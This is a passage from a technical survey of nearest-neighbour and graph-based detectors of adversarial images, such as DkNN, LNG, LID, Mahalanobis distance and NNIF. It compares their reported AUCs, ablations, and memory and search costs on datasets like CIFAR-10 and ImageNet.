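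LNG also depends on adversarial examples. Abusnaina and colleagues needed them to train the graph classifier, even when they tested LNG with a clean reference set. In *Be Your Own Neighborhood*, He, Yang and colleagues (2022) describe LNG as more efficient than DkNN but criticise it for needing adversarial examples to build the graph. That criticism is slightly too strong, because the reference set can be clean.

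Both designs are tied to one classifier. Vashagh and Razavi-Far point out that a new classifier has different internal representations, so a detector built for the old one may stop working. With DkNN, the defender would have to recompute the stored representations and the calibration scores. With LNG, the defender would also have to generate new adversarial examples and retrain or adapt the graph classifier. Vashagh and Razavi-Far designed their own detector to transfer between classifiers. The nodes of its graph are the layers' representations of a single input, with no stored neighbours.

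### How the detector was tested

Abusnaina and colleagues tested LNG on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and STL-10, a set of photographs with ten classes and relatively few labelled images.

| Dataset | Classifier | Classifier accuracy | Reference images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.41% | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| STL-10 | ResNet-20 | 82.30% | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet-121 | 75% | 40,000 | 10,000 |

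The researchers trained the CIFAR-10 and STL-10 classifiers on separate sets of 45,000 and 4,000 images, and used a ready-made classifier for ImageNet. They discarded reference and test images that the classifier got wrong. For CIFAR-10, they evaluated the detector on 100 random test images per class.

All the attacks were untargeted. For each one, the researchers chose the smallest change that still fooled the classifier more than half the time, because smaller changes are harder to detect. For example, the L-infinity limit was 0.02 for PGD and 0.05 for FGSM.

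They compared LNG with several other detectors, including DkNN and these two:

- LID, or local intrinsic dimensionality, estimates how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from the input.
- Hu and colleagues' detector adds random noise to the input and counts how many attack steps it takes to change the predicted class.

### Results on seen attacks

The table gives the AUC for each detector. In these tests, Abusnaina and colleagues trained LNG and LID on the same attack used for testing.

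| Dataset | Attack | DkNN | LID | Hu et al. | LNG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 61.50% | 73.56% | 84.44% | 99.88% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 51.18% | 67.95% | 58.55% | 91.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | CW | 61.46% | 55.60% | 90.99% | 89.74% |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 52.11% | 56.25% | 53.54% | 84.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | Square | 59.51% | 85.93% | 95.83% | 98.82% |
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary | 70.11% | 99.48% | 90.71% | 99.98% |
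| STL-10 | FGSM | 60.66% | 80.84% | 57.86% | 99.40% |
| STL-10 | PGD | 59.33% | 74.12% | 86.45% | 99.35% |
| STL-10 | CW | 57.49% | 60.87% | 81.07% | 93.95% |
| STL-10 | AutoAttack | 60.77% | 73.44% | 64.01% | 99.37% |
| STL-10 | Square | 50.10% | 73.78% | 80.64% | 82.20% |
| STL-10 | Boundary | 62.93% | 99.86% | 59.74% | 100% |
| ImageNet | FGSM | 89.20% | 99.26% | 72.59% | 99.53% |
| ImageNet | PGD | 78.00% | 98.14% | 86.00% | 98.42% |
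| ImageNet | CW | 68.80% | 58.75% | 80.82% | 86.05% |
| ImageNet | Boundary | 76.80% | 100% | 63.20% | 100% |

LNG had the highest AUC in 14 of the 16 tests. It tied with LID against the Boundary attack on ImageNet, and Hu and colleagues' detector did slightly better against CW on CIFAR-10. LNG's lead over the next-best detector was largest against AutoAttack, at about 28 points on CIFAR-10 and 26 on STL-10.

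LID is the fairest comparison because it had the same training advantage as LNG. On ImageNet, the two were almost equal against every attack except CW, where LNG led by 27 points. DkNN and Hu and colleagues' detector have identical figures for seen and unseen attacks, which suggests that the researchers did not retrain them for each attack. LNG's lead over those two therefore comes partly from training on the attack and partly from its design. Its AUC falls sharply on some attacks it was not trained on.

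### Why DkNN may have scored so low

DkNN's AUC of 51.18% against PGD on CIFAR-10 was barely better than guessing. This result can't be compared directly with Papernot and McDaniel's seemingly conflicting finding that most adversarial images had low credibility, because they used other datasets and smaller networks and did not report an AUC.

A closer comparison is *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors* (Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes, 2019), which turned DkNN into a detector by training a logistic regression, a simple classifier based on a weighted sum, on DkNN's p-values. Abusnaina and colleagues followed this approach, but their version scored much lower on CIFAR-10. In the LNG tests it had an AUC of 51.18% against PGD and 61.50% against FGSM, compared with 86.83% and 87.81% for Cohen and colleagues' version.

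One difference is the choice of layers. Cohen and colleagues used only the final hidden layer, because DkNN gave "very poor results" when it used all the layers. Abusnaina and colleagues used the output of every block of the network. The choice of layers can't be the whole explanation, because they also tested a simpler nearest-neighbour detector that used only the final hidden layer, and it reached just 54.46% against PGD. On ImageNet, the version with many layers reached 89.20% against FGSM, compared with 51.60% for the simpler detector.

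The reference sets also differed. Cohen and colleagues searched 49,000 training images. Abusnaina and colleagues had at most 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images and their adversarial copies. They set k to 200, which is large when each class has only about 500 clean examples. The adversarial copies could also have made DkNN worse. If a stored copy keeps its original label but lies among images of another class, it adds disagreement to the neighbourhoods of clean inputs.

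The attacks may also have been harder to detect. Because the researchers chose small changes, some attacks may have failed to fool the classifier. The researchers do not say whether they removed these failed attacks from the test. If the failed attacks were kept, DkNN would have had to flag images whose labels and neighbours were still correct.

LID's scores suggest that the test conditions hurt DkNN more than any flaw specific to it did. On CIFAR-10, LID had an AUC of 93.24% for PGD and 97.82% for CW in Cohen and colleagues' tests, but only 67.95% and 55.60% in the LNG tests. The smaller reference set, the classifier, the attacks or the tuning apparently hurt both methods. The 40-point gap between LNG and DkNN on PGD therefore probably overstates LNG's advantage over a well-tuned DkNN.

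### Where LNG's gain comes from

Abusnaina and colleagues ran ablations, which are tests that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. They compared clean and augmented reference sets, and also replaced LNG's graph with a plain neighbour graph that keeps the links from the original search. These are the AUCs:

| Dataset | Attack | Plain graph, clean set | Plain graph, augmented set | LNG, clean set | LNG, augmented set |
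|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 97.38% | 99.54% | 99.24% | 99.88% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 54.29% | 85.78% | 85.62% | 91.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | CW | 86.45% | 89.63% | 89.91% | 89.74% |
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary | 99.92% | 99.89% | 99.96% | 99.98% |
| ImageNet | FGSM | 97.25% | 99.58% | 99.40% | 99.53% |
| ImageNet | PGD | 90.78% | 98.36% | 94.98% | 98.42% |
| ImageNet | CW | 50.49% | 79.03% | 81.24% | 86.05% |
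| ImageNet | Boundary | 99.91% | 100% | 99.99% | 100% |

For PGD on CIFAR-10, the plain graph with a reference set of clean examples performed close to chance. Adding adversarial examples to the set raised the AUC by about 31 points, and so did switching to LNG's graph instead. Doing both raised it by 37 points, far less than the sum of the two gains. The results for CW on ImageNet follow the same pattern, so the two changes seem to supply much of the same information.

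The plain graph with a clean set already scored at least 97% against FGSM and Boundary, so neither change could add much. LNG did very slightly better against CW on CIFAR-10 without the stored adversarial examples.

The researchers also tried other graph shapes, all with the augmented reference set:

| Dataset | Attack | No edges | Plain graph | Plain graph with the input joined to every node | All nodes joined | LNG |
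|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 87.21% | 85.78% | 88.67% | 87.72% | 91.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | CW | 87.53% | 89.63% | 91.51% | 90.67% | 89.74% |
| ImageNet | PGD | 98.51% | 98.36% | 98.23% | 98.35% | 98.42% |
| ImageNet | CW | 77.42% | 79.03% | 78.19% | 79.74% | 86.05% |

The graph with no edges beat the plain graph against PGD on both datasets, even though its attention layers can't combine information from different nodes. So with an augmented reference set, most of the AUC doesn't depend on the edges.

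Learned edges clearly helped for CW on ImageNet, where LNG beat the next-best graph shape by more than six AUC points. They also helped for PGD on CIFAR-10, though about half of LNG's lead over the plain graph there came from joining the input to every neighbour, which requires no learning. For CW on CIFAR-10, the plain graph with those extra links did better than LNG. Abusnaina and colleagues report one AUC per version, with no range across repeated training runs, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

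In all of these ablations, the graph classifier was still trained on the attack used in the test. Even when the reference set is clean, meaning it contains no adversarial examples, the classifier has learned from them. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing LNG with two neural networks that did not use neighbours, one of which worked directly on the image and its representation. LNG did better at every strength of FGSM they tried on CIFAR-10. They did not report this comparison for PGD or CW, so it is unclear how much the neighbours help against these harder attacks.

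The choice of k also relied on FGSM, one of the easiest attacks for LNG to detect. The researchers chose k = 5 using the plain graph on CIFAR-10, where the AUC was at least 98.86% for every k from 3 to 6. Such small differences are weak evidence that five neighbours is the best choice for PGD or CW, or for ImageNet. The AUC of 99.54% for k = 5 is exactly the plain graph's FGSM result in the ablations, which suggests that they may have chosen k on the same images they used for the final test.

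## What other signals can be read from stored neighbours?

Besides DkNN's label counts and LNG's graphs, detectors can use the distance to an input's neighbours, how those neighbours are spread out, or whether they are the training examples that support the prediction. Some defences use the neighbours to correct the network's answer instead of detecting attacks.

### Distance to the neighbours

The simplest signal is the distance from an input to its k-th nearest stored neighbour. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) uses a method by Sun and colleagues that stores the representations of clean examples, scaled to length 1, and records the distance from each one to its own k-th nearest neighbour. The defender sets the threshold by choosing a false-alarm rate. With 1,000 stored examples and a rate of 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest distance, and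 any input whose k-th neighbour is farther away counts as an outlier.

This method needs no labels or attack examples. It is also called deep k-nearest neighbours, but it shares little with DkNN beyond the neighbour search.

Kernel density estimation gives a related score. Every stored example adds an amount that shrinks with its distance from the input, so a low total means the input is in a region with few stored examples.

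### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Two inputs can have neighbours at the same average distance but arranged differently. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) illustrate this in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* with a clean and an adversarial point. Both have 50 neighbours at an average distance of 0.19 and a kernel density of 0.92, but their local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is about 1.53 for the clean point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

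LID estimates the number of dimensions in which the data spread out around a point. If examples lie evenly on a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle gives four times as many neighbours, or 2². If they fill a solid, doubling the radius of a sphere gives eight times as many, or 2³. LID estimates this exponent from the distances to the k nearest neighbours:

LID(x) = −(mean of ln(r_i / r_k))^(−1)

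Here r_i is the distance to the i-th neighbour and r_k is the distance to the farthest of the k. Suppose k is 3:

| Distances | ln(r_i / r_k) | Mean | LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | −1.39, −0.69, 0 | −0.693 | 1.44 |
| 3, 3.5, 4 | −0.29, −0.13, 0 | −0.140 | 7.12 |

The second value is higher because the neighbours are all at nearly the same distance. This is typical of high-dimensional data, where most of a ball's volume lies near its surface. LID depends only on the ratios between the distances, not on how far away the neighbours are, so distances of 10, 20 and 40 also give 1.44.

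Ma and colleagues expected adversarial examples to have a high LID. Natural images vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels would allow, so they lie near surfaces with relatively few dimensions in the space of all possible images. An attack can change every pixel, so it is likely to push an image off its surface. The image's neighbours may then come from several surfaces and together spread over more dimensions than the examples on any one surface.

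The detector compares each input with a random batch of 100 clean training examples and computes LID at every layer, using 20 or 30 neighbours. A logistic regression combines the scores. It must be trained on adversarial images as well as clean and randomly noisy images, which are both labelled as harmless. The noise is as large as the adversarial changes, so the detector can't succeed by flagging every altered image.

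When Ma and colleagues trained and tested the detector on the CW attack, its AUC was 99.24% on MNIST, 98.94% on CIFAR-10 and 97.60% on SVHN. Against a one-step gradient attack on CIFAR-10, its AUC was only 82.38%. For CW on CIFAR-10, the scores separated clean and adversarial images only in the later layers and most clearly at the softmax output.

LID estimates from a batch of 100 are unstable, and Ma and colleagues found that a batch of 1,000 could improve detection. The signal also depends on how the attacker made the image. Lu, Chen and Yu found LID ineffective for adversarial examples made on a different network (*On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, 2018).

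### Mahalanobis distance

A defender can also replace the stored examples with a summary of each class. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, store the average representation of each class and one covariance matrix per layer, shared by all classes. This matrix describes how much the representations vary in each direction around their class averages.

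The detector measures the squared Mahalanobis distance from the input to each class average and keeps the smallest:

d²(x) = min over classes c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Here f(x) is the input's representation, μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix. Suppose a class has an average of (0, 0), a variance of 4 horizontally and 0.25 vertically, and no correlation between the two directions. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the average in Euclidean distance. But the squared Mahalanobis distance is 4/4 = 1 for the first and 4/0.25 = 16 for the second, because clean examples rarely lie that far from the average vertically.

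Before computing the final score, Lee and colleagues alter the input slightly to bring it closer to the nearest class. They found that this helps separate normal from abnormal inputs. They then combine the scores from all the layers, using weights from a logistic regression trained on clean and adversarial examples. A defender who used only one layer could set a threshold from clean examples alone.

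The summary is much smaller than a reference set. For 50,000 examples in ten classes, with 512 numbers per representation, one layer needs about 267,000 numbers instead of 25.6 million. But the summary loses the local arrangement of the examples. If a class contains close-up faces and full-body photographs that form two separate clusters, the class average may lie in the gap between them. An input in that gap would look typical, although a neighbour search would find no clean example nearby. With only the summary, the defender also can't show a user the examples most similar to an input.

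Lee and colleagues justify the summary by assuming that each class forms a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, cloud. They note that a classifier built on such clouds with a shared covariance has the same form as a softmax classifier. They also found that assigning each image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as the network's own classifier. That accuracy shows that the averages and covariance separate the classes well, but not that the clouds are Gaussian.

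The shared covariance is another simplification, since some classes vary more than others. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, estimate a separate covariance matrix for each class. They also reduce the effect of contaminated data, in one method by basing the estimate on the most tightly clustered subset of examples, so a few outliers can't make a class look more varied than it is.

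Despite the lost detail, Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUC than LID in 23 of Lee and colleagues' 24 tests on seen attacks. Against CW on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, its AUC was 95.84%, compared with 82.23% for LID. It also outperformed LID in 17 of Cohen and colleagues' 18 tests. However, in their tests on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Mahalanobis distance reached only 74.43% against CW, compared with 93.77% for DkNN. The summary may therefore lose more useful information when there are many classes.

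### Training examples that support the prediction

Cohen and colleagues' detector, NNIF, checks whether the training examples most responsible for a prediction are also close to the input. For a clean image, the most responsible examples and the closest ones should largely be the same. An attack may move the image's representation so that they no longer match.

To find the responsible examples, NNIF uses influence functions, which estimate how the error on an input x would change if a training example z counted slightly more during training:

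I(z, x) = −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the network's error and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the network's weights. H is the matrix of second derivatives, which accounts for how the gradient changes. A negative result means that giving z more weight would lower the error on x, so z is helpful, while a positive result means that z is harmful.

NNIF then works as follows:

1. It selects the M most helpful and M most harmful training examples for the network's prediction.
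2. It ranks all the training examples by their distance from the input's representation.
3. It records the rank and distance of each selected example.
4. A logistic regression, trained on clean and adversarial images, classifies the input from these numbers.

For a clean image, the most helpful examples might rank among the 50 nearest. If they rank in the thousands, the prediction depends on examples that the network does not represent as similar to the input.

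Cohen and colleagues tested detectors against six attacks on three datasets, each time training the detectors on the same attack used in the test. NNIF had the highest AUC in 14 of the 18 tests and tied for the highest in another. Its largest lead was against PGD on CIFAR-100, where it reached 96.60% and the next-best detector, Mahalanobis distance, reached 78.53%.

Most of the signal came from the distances to the helpful examples. When Cohen and colleagues tested detection on CIFAR-10 against DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly moves an image towards the nearest decision boundary, these distances alone gave an AUC of 99.79%, compared with 99.82% for all the measurements together. The ranks of the harmful examples gave only 66.14%. A defender could therefore use a single threshold on the distances to the helpful examples, but would still have to find those examples. That search is so slow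 that Cohen and colleagues considered only 10,000 of the 49,000 training examples for each test image.

### Learning a better space for the search

These detectors all search representations that the network learned for classification, in which Euclidean distance may measure similarity poorly. *Deep Latent Defence* (Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) trains additional networks, called encoders, to produce representations better suited to a neighbour search.

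They first train the classifier on adversarial examples with the correct labels, which is called adversarial training. They then attach encoders to its early layers, three for MNIST and two for SVHN. Each encoder compresses its layer's output to 10 numbers for MNIST or 100 for SVHN. Training pulls the encoded examples of the same class together and pushes those of different classes at least a set distance apart. Papernot and Frosst do the opposite, bringing the classes closer together in the hidden layers.

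For each input, the detector finds the 10 nearest training examples in each encoder's space and counts those whose label differs from the classifier's prediction. It flags the input if the total exceeds a threshold set on 750 clean examples. The reference set contains only clean examples. Zizzo and colleagues found that adding adversarial examples that the network classified correctly made the detector worse. In contrast, adding adversarial examples usually helped LNG. One possible reason for the difference is that LNG's classifier can learn what adversarial neighbours look like, while this detector only counts mismatched labels.

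Zizzo and colleagues count a defence as successful if the classifier labels an adversarial image correctly or the detector flags it. On SVHN, adding the detector to adversarial training raised the success rate from 22.59% to 79.69% against PGD and from 3.24% to 99.41% against CW, but the detector also flagged 10.02% of clean images. On MNIST, adversarial training alone achieved a success rate of 91.20% against PGD. The detector raised it to 97.56% and flagged 1.96% of clean images.

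Encoders on later layers added little. By that stage, an adversarial image that fools the classifier closely resembles the class it is mistaken for, so its neighbours' labels match the wrong prediction. LID does not use labels, which may be why it could still detect attacks in late layers.

### An earlier graph of clean and adversarial examples

*MARGIN* (Anirudh, Thiagarajan and colleagues, 2017) placed clean and adversarial examples in one neighbour graph before LNG did. The graph contained 2,000 MNIST test images, half of them adversarial, with edges between images that were neighbours in the attacked network's representation space.

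MARGIN first gives each image a score, such as its kernel density among training examples of the predicted class. It then subtracts a weighted average of the neighbours' scores and squares the difference, which highlights images whose scores differ sharply from their neighbours' scores. For an image that scores 0.9, the result is 0.36 if its neighbours average 0.3, but only 0.01 if they average 0.8.

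Anirudh and colleagues found that this separated clean and adversarial images better than the original scores did, with a small overlap for CW. Their method, MARGIN, built a graph of clean and adversarial examples in a representation space before LNG did. LNG's contribution is to build a separate graph around each input, learn the edges and train a classifier on the result, whereas MARGIN scores a whole collection of images at once without a trained classifier.

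Anirudh and colleagues also used MARGIN to find training examples whose labels disagree with those of their neighbours. Other researchers use deep k-nearest neighbours in a similar way to remove poisoned training data. This problem differs from detecting adversarial inputs because the attacker has tampered with the training set rather than with an input to the trained model.

### Using neighbours to correct the prediction

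*Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search* (Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2019) replaces the network's prediction for an input with its predictions for similar images. The defence computes the network's class probabilities for every stored image in advance. For the search, it averages each feature over the image and compresses the result, typically to 256 numbers. It then finds the input's 50 nearest neighbours and takes a weighted average of their class probabilities.

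The best weighting gives more weight to neighbours that the classifier labels with high confidence. Each neighbour's weight is the sum of the cubed gaps between its highest class probability and each of the next 20. If one neighbour has a top probability of 90% and another has 30%, with the rest spread evenly over the next 20 classes in both cases, the first gets about 39 times as much weight. This reduces the influence of stored images that don't belong to any of the classifier's categories.

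Dubey and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet with PGD. The length of each change was 6% of the length of the image's own pixel vector. The table gives the classification accuracy:

| Stored images | Clean images | Attack made on the same network | Attack made on a smaller network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no defence) | 76.1% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| 1.3 million ImageNet training images | 47.1% | 28.6% | 31.2% |
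| 1 billion images with relevant hashtags | 68.1% | 46.2% | 58.7% |
| 50 billion random images | 67.6% | 42.7% | 49.1% |

The billion images with relevant hashtags gave better results than the 50 billion random ones. Part of the difference may be because the largest database used more compressed features. In a separate comparison with equal numbers of images, selecting relevant ones raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points.

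The method needs no attack examples, but it lowers accuracy on clean images by at least 8 points. It also gives limited protection when the attacker has the same image database.

*PeerNets* (Svoboda, Masci and colleagues, 2018) uses neighbours inside the network instead. It adds layers that compare an image with a small set of stored images, called peers. For the feature vector at each position in the image, an added layer finds the 10 most similar vectors anywhere in the peers and replaces the original with their weighted average. Graph attention, which LNG later used to classify graphs, sets the weights. Later layers therefore process an image rebuilt from the peers' features, which may remove some of the adversarial change.

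The defender has to train the network with these layers, but needs no attack examples. In tests, Svoboda and colleagues used 50 peers for MNIST and 500 for CIFAR-100. For CIFAR-10, they used 50 or 100 and averaged the results over several random selections.

On CIFAR-10, the PeerNets version with 50 peers and 10 selections reduced accuracy on clean images from 92.73% to 89.30%. Svoboda and colleagues also tested a universal perturbation, a single alteration that an attacker adds to every image. At the highest strength, it changed the predicted label for 77.34% of images with the ordinary network and 28.31% with PeerNets. The advantage was smaller against a strong FGSM attack with ε = 0.1, which changed 89.70% of labels with the ordinary network and 61.60% with PeerNets.

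### What recent work still uses

LID and Mahalanobis distance are still in use as baselines and as parts of new detectors. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues test them, along with neighbour distance and kernel density, on vision-language models. Their LID detector uses logistic regression to combine scores from several layers, while the other three detectors each need only a threshold on one score. In models that merge image and text, the LID detector also includes the merged representation.

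Researchers have also applied LID to speech and text. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) measures LID at each layer of the speech models WavLM and wav2vec 2.0, and *Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) applies it to prompts for language models. *GradID* (2025) measures the intrinsic dimension of the network's gradients instead of its representations, and predicts that it will be lower for adversarial examples than for clean ones, so a high dimension does not always indicate an attack.

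*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) and *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) both include Mahalanobis distance among their comparison methods. In the second paper, a study of medical images, it was less accurate and raised more false alarms than a method that adds random noise to the input. Mahalanobis distance can also fail against attackers who know it is being used. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), its detection rate fell from 100% to 0% once the attack included a small penalty on the distance.

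### The designs compared

The table describes each design in its original form.

| Design | Stored data | What it measures | Use of attack examples | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DkNN | Clean representations and labels from every layer | Disagreement among neighbours' labels | None | Label and credibility |
| LNG | Clean and adversarial representations from one layer | Graph of neighbours | In the reference set and to train the classifier | Clean or adversarial |
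| k-th neighbour distance | Clean representations | Distance to the k-th neighbour | None | Typical or outlier |
| LID | Batches of clean examples | Growth in the number of neighbours with distance | To train the classifier | Clean or adversarial |
| Mahalanobis distance | Class averages and a shared covariance matrix per layer | Distance to the nearest class | To weight the layers | Clean or adversarial |
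| NNIF | Clean training examples and their representations | Rank and distance of influential examples | To train the classifier | Clean or adversarial |
| Deep Latent Defence | Clean representations from encoders, with labels | Disagreement between neighbours' labels and the prediction | To train the network and encoders | Label, or a warning |
| MARGIN | Graph of the images under test | Difference between an image's score and its neighbours' scores | None for training | Score for each image |
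| Dubey and colleagues' web-scale search | Compressed features and class probabilities | Weighted average of neighbours' predictions | None | Corrected label |
| PeerNets | 50 to 500 peer images | Similar features in the peers | None | Label from the modified network |

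## What do storage and search cost?

A reference-set detector needs memory for its stored representations and time to search them. The defender also has to build the reference set and rebuild it whenever the classifier changes.

### Memory

The stored representations take up:

memory = number of examples × numbers per example, summed over the layers × bytes per number

A standard floating-point number takes four bytes. If an early DkNN layer outputs 20,000 numbers per example and the reference set has 60,000 examples, that layer's outputs alone take 60,000 × 20,000 × 4 bytes, or 4.8 GB.

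LNG needs much less storage because it keeps one short vector per example. On ImageNet, 40,000 clean images and their adversarial copies give 80,000 vectors of 1,024 numbers, or about 328 MB. The real figure was probably lower, because Abusnaina and colleagues discarded images that the classifier mislabelled. At the classifier's accuracy of 75%, about 60,000 vectors would remain, taking 246 MB.

In DkNN, the early layers take most of the memory. These are the sizes for the MNIST network that Papernot and McDaniel used, with 60,000 training images:

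| Layer | Numbers per image | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 12,544 | 3.01 GB |
| Second convolution | 3,200 | 768 MB |
| Third convolution | 128 | 31 MB |
| Output | 10 | 2.4 MB |
| Total | 15,882 | 3.81 GB |

The first layer accounts for 79% of the total, and the storage needed grows with image size. In DenseNet-121, the ImageNet classifier used in the LNG tests, the first layer outputs 64 maps of 112 by 112 values, or about 803,000 numbers. Storing these outputs for 80,000 images would take 257 GB.

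### Exact search

The simplest search compares the input with every stored vector. For the 20,000-number layer, this takes 1.2 billion multiplications per input, and the computer has to read all 4.8 GB. At 20 GB per second, reading alone takes about a quarter of a second. The same search over LNG's ImageNet vectors takes 82 million multiplications and about 16 milliseconds of reading.

A ball tree avoids some of the comparisons by grouping the stored vectors into nested balls. The search skips any ball that is too far away to contain a closer neighbour. *ASK* (2021), a paper on attacking and defending nearest-neighbour classifiers, estimates that a ball-tree search takes around k log n steps for n stored examples. For 60,000 examples, log n is only about 16 (in base 2). That estimate is optimistic for deep representations, because in thousands of dimensions the balls overlap so much that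 the search can skip few of them.

### How hashing works

DkNN uses locality-sensitive hashing, which gives each vector a short code so that similar vectors often get the same code. The search then examines only the stored vectors whose code matches the input's. Papernot and McDaniel took their method from *Practical and Optimal LSH for Angular Distance* (Andoni, Indyk and colleagues, 2015). It computes a code in three steps:

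1. Scale the vector to length 1.
2. Rotate it, using a random rotation that stays the same for all vectors.
3. Find the coordinate with the largest absolute value. Its position and sign are the code.

For example, here are four vectors after rotation:

| Vector | Coordinates | Code | Distance from input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (0.66, −0.70, 0.27) | −2 | |
| A | (0.60, −0.75, 0.28) | −2 | 0.08 |
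| B | (0.70, −0.66, 0.27) | +1 | 0.06 |
| C | (−0.50, 0.20, 0.84) | +3 | 1.58 |

The search finds A and correctly ignores C. But it misses B, the input's nearest neighbour, because B's largest coordinate is the first instead of the second.

To reduce such misses, the defender builds several tables of codes, each with its own rotation. The search collects every stored vector that matches the input in at least one table, then ranks them by their exact similarity to the input. If a true neighbour has a 30% chance of matching in any one table, a search of ten tables misses it about 3% of the time.

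More tables take more memory, so Andoni and colleagues also check the next most likely codes in each table. In the example, the input's second-largest coordinate gives the code +1, and checking that code would find B.

The method works because unrelated vectors rarely match. With d dimensions there are 2d codes, so two perpendicular vectors match with probability 1/(2d), or 1 in 2,048 for vectors of 1,024 numbers. For two vectors at distance τ, Andoni and colleagues prove that the probability p of a match follows

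ln(1/p) = τ² / (4 − τ²) × ln d + a smaller term

The fraction is about 0.07 at a distance of 0.5 and 1 at a distance of 1.41, where vectors are perpendicular. Matches between unrelated vectors therefore become rare much faster than matches between close vectors as the number of dimensions grows.

The rotation itself can be slow. A full rotation of 20,000 numbers takes 400 million multiplications, a third of the computation needed for the exact search. Andoni and colleagues replace it with three rounds of random sign changes, each followed by a fast mixing step called a Hadamard transform. Together, the three rounds take on the order of a million operations. An earlier method with similar guarantees was too slow to use. According to *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024), computing one of its codes takes considerably more computation than an exhaustive search over a million points.

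On datasets of about 100,000 to 100 million points, Andoni and colleagues' hashing method was up to 700 times faster than an exact search. DkNN's reference sets were smaller than that, so the gain was probably smaller. Hashing doesn't save memory, because the defender still needs the full vectors to rank the candidates.

### What approximate search may miss

When the search misses a neighbour, a more distant example takes its place. If that example has a different label, DkNN's count of neighbour labels changes. Detectors that measure distance will overestimate how far the input is from the clean data.

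DkNN's guarantee on false alarms doesn't require an exact search, because conformal prediction works with any score that the defender computes in the same way for calibration examples and new inputs. But errors from approximate search add noise to the scores, which could make attacks harder to distinguish from clean inputs. Neither Papernot and McDaniel nor Abusnaina and colleagues compare how well detection works with exact and approximate search, so the size of this effect is unknown.

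### One-off costs and costs per input

| | DkNN | LNG |
|---|---|---|
| Once: run the classifier | On every reference and calibration example | On every clean and adversarial reference example |
| Once: make adversarial copies | No | Yes |
| Once: train a detector | No | Yes |
| Per input: run the classifier | One pass | One pass |
| Per input: search | At every layer | At one layer, over two hops |
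| Per input: decide | Count labels | Run the graph classifier |

Generating the adversarial copies can take more computation than any other one-off step. Abusnaina and colleagues ran PGD for 50 steps, and each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the classifier. For 40,000 ImageNet images, that is two million forward passes and two million backward passes for a single attack. They made AutoAttack and Square examples only for CIFAR-10 and STL-10, citing limited memory and resources, so they have no ImageNet results for those two attacks.

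A defender using LNG could also compute the neighbours of each stored example in advance, because they rarely change when a new input arrives. The defender would then search only for the new input's own neighbours.

Abusnaina and colleagues measured the average time per image for LNG and for Hu and colleagues' detector, which repeatedly attacks the input to see how easily its label changes:

| Dataset | LNG | Hu et al. |
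|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.55 seconds | 14.05 seconds |
| ImageNet | 1.53 seconds | 5.66 seconds |

LNG's times include every step from computing the representation to classifying the graph. They are almost equal, even though the ImageNet reference set was several times larger, so the search probably accounts for little of the time. The researchers do not break down the total, name the hardware or give times for DkNN and LID. At 1.55 seconds per image, a system that handles one image at a time could check about 56,000 a day. That may be enough for reviewing uploaded documents but is far too slow for live video.

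### Ways to reduce the cost

Leaving out the first layer would reduce the MNIST store from 3.8 GB to 0.8 GB. The effect on detection depends on the dataset. In Abusnaina and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a simpler detector that used only the final hidden layer had a higher AUC than the many-layer DkNN against all six attacks, by 0.3 to 14 points. On ImageNet, its AUC was lower against all four attacks, by 18 to 38 points. Leaving out the first layer would also remove the layer that Papernot and McDaniel relied on to make adaptive attacks difficult.

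A defender can shorten the stored vectors by averaging each filter's output over the whole image, as Dubey and colleagues did for their web-scale search. In the MNIST network, this would reduce the first layer's output from 12,544 numbers to 64, but it would lose the position of each feature. Zizzo and colleagues trained encoders instead. Their three MNIST encoders output a total of 30 numbers per image, so 60,000 images take 7.2 MB, and the detector still improved on adversarial training alone.

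*A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) presents JTLA, a detector that counts neighbours' labels at each layer, as DkNN does. It then checks whether the counts are normal for the predicted class and for each class the input might really belong to. To save memory and time, JTLA reduces the dimension of the representations and uses NN-descent, an approximate search that starts from random neighbours and improves them by checking the neighbours' own neighbours. JTLA can also test layers in pairs, but 50 layers form 1,225 pairs, and Raghuram and colleagues consider this inefficient beyond a few tens of layers.

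**Smaller reference sets.** Leaving out the adversarial copies halves LNG's storage. In the ablations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the effect on AUC ranged from a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of 5.8 points, the latter against PGD on CIFAR-10. Abusnaina and colleagues did not test how the number of clean examples affects detection.

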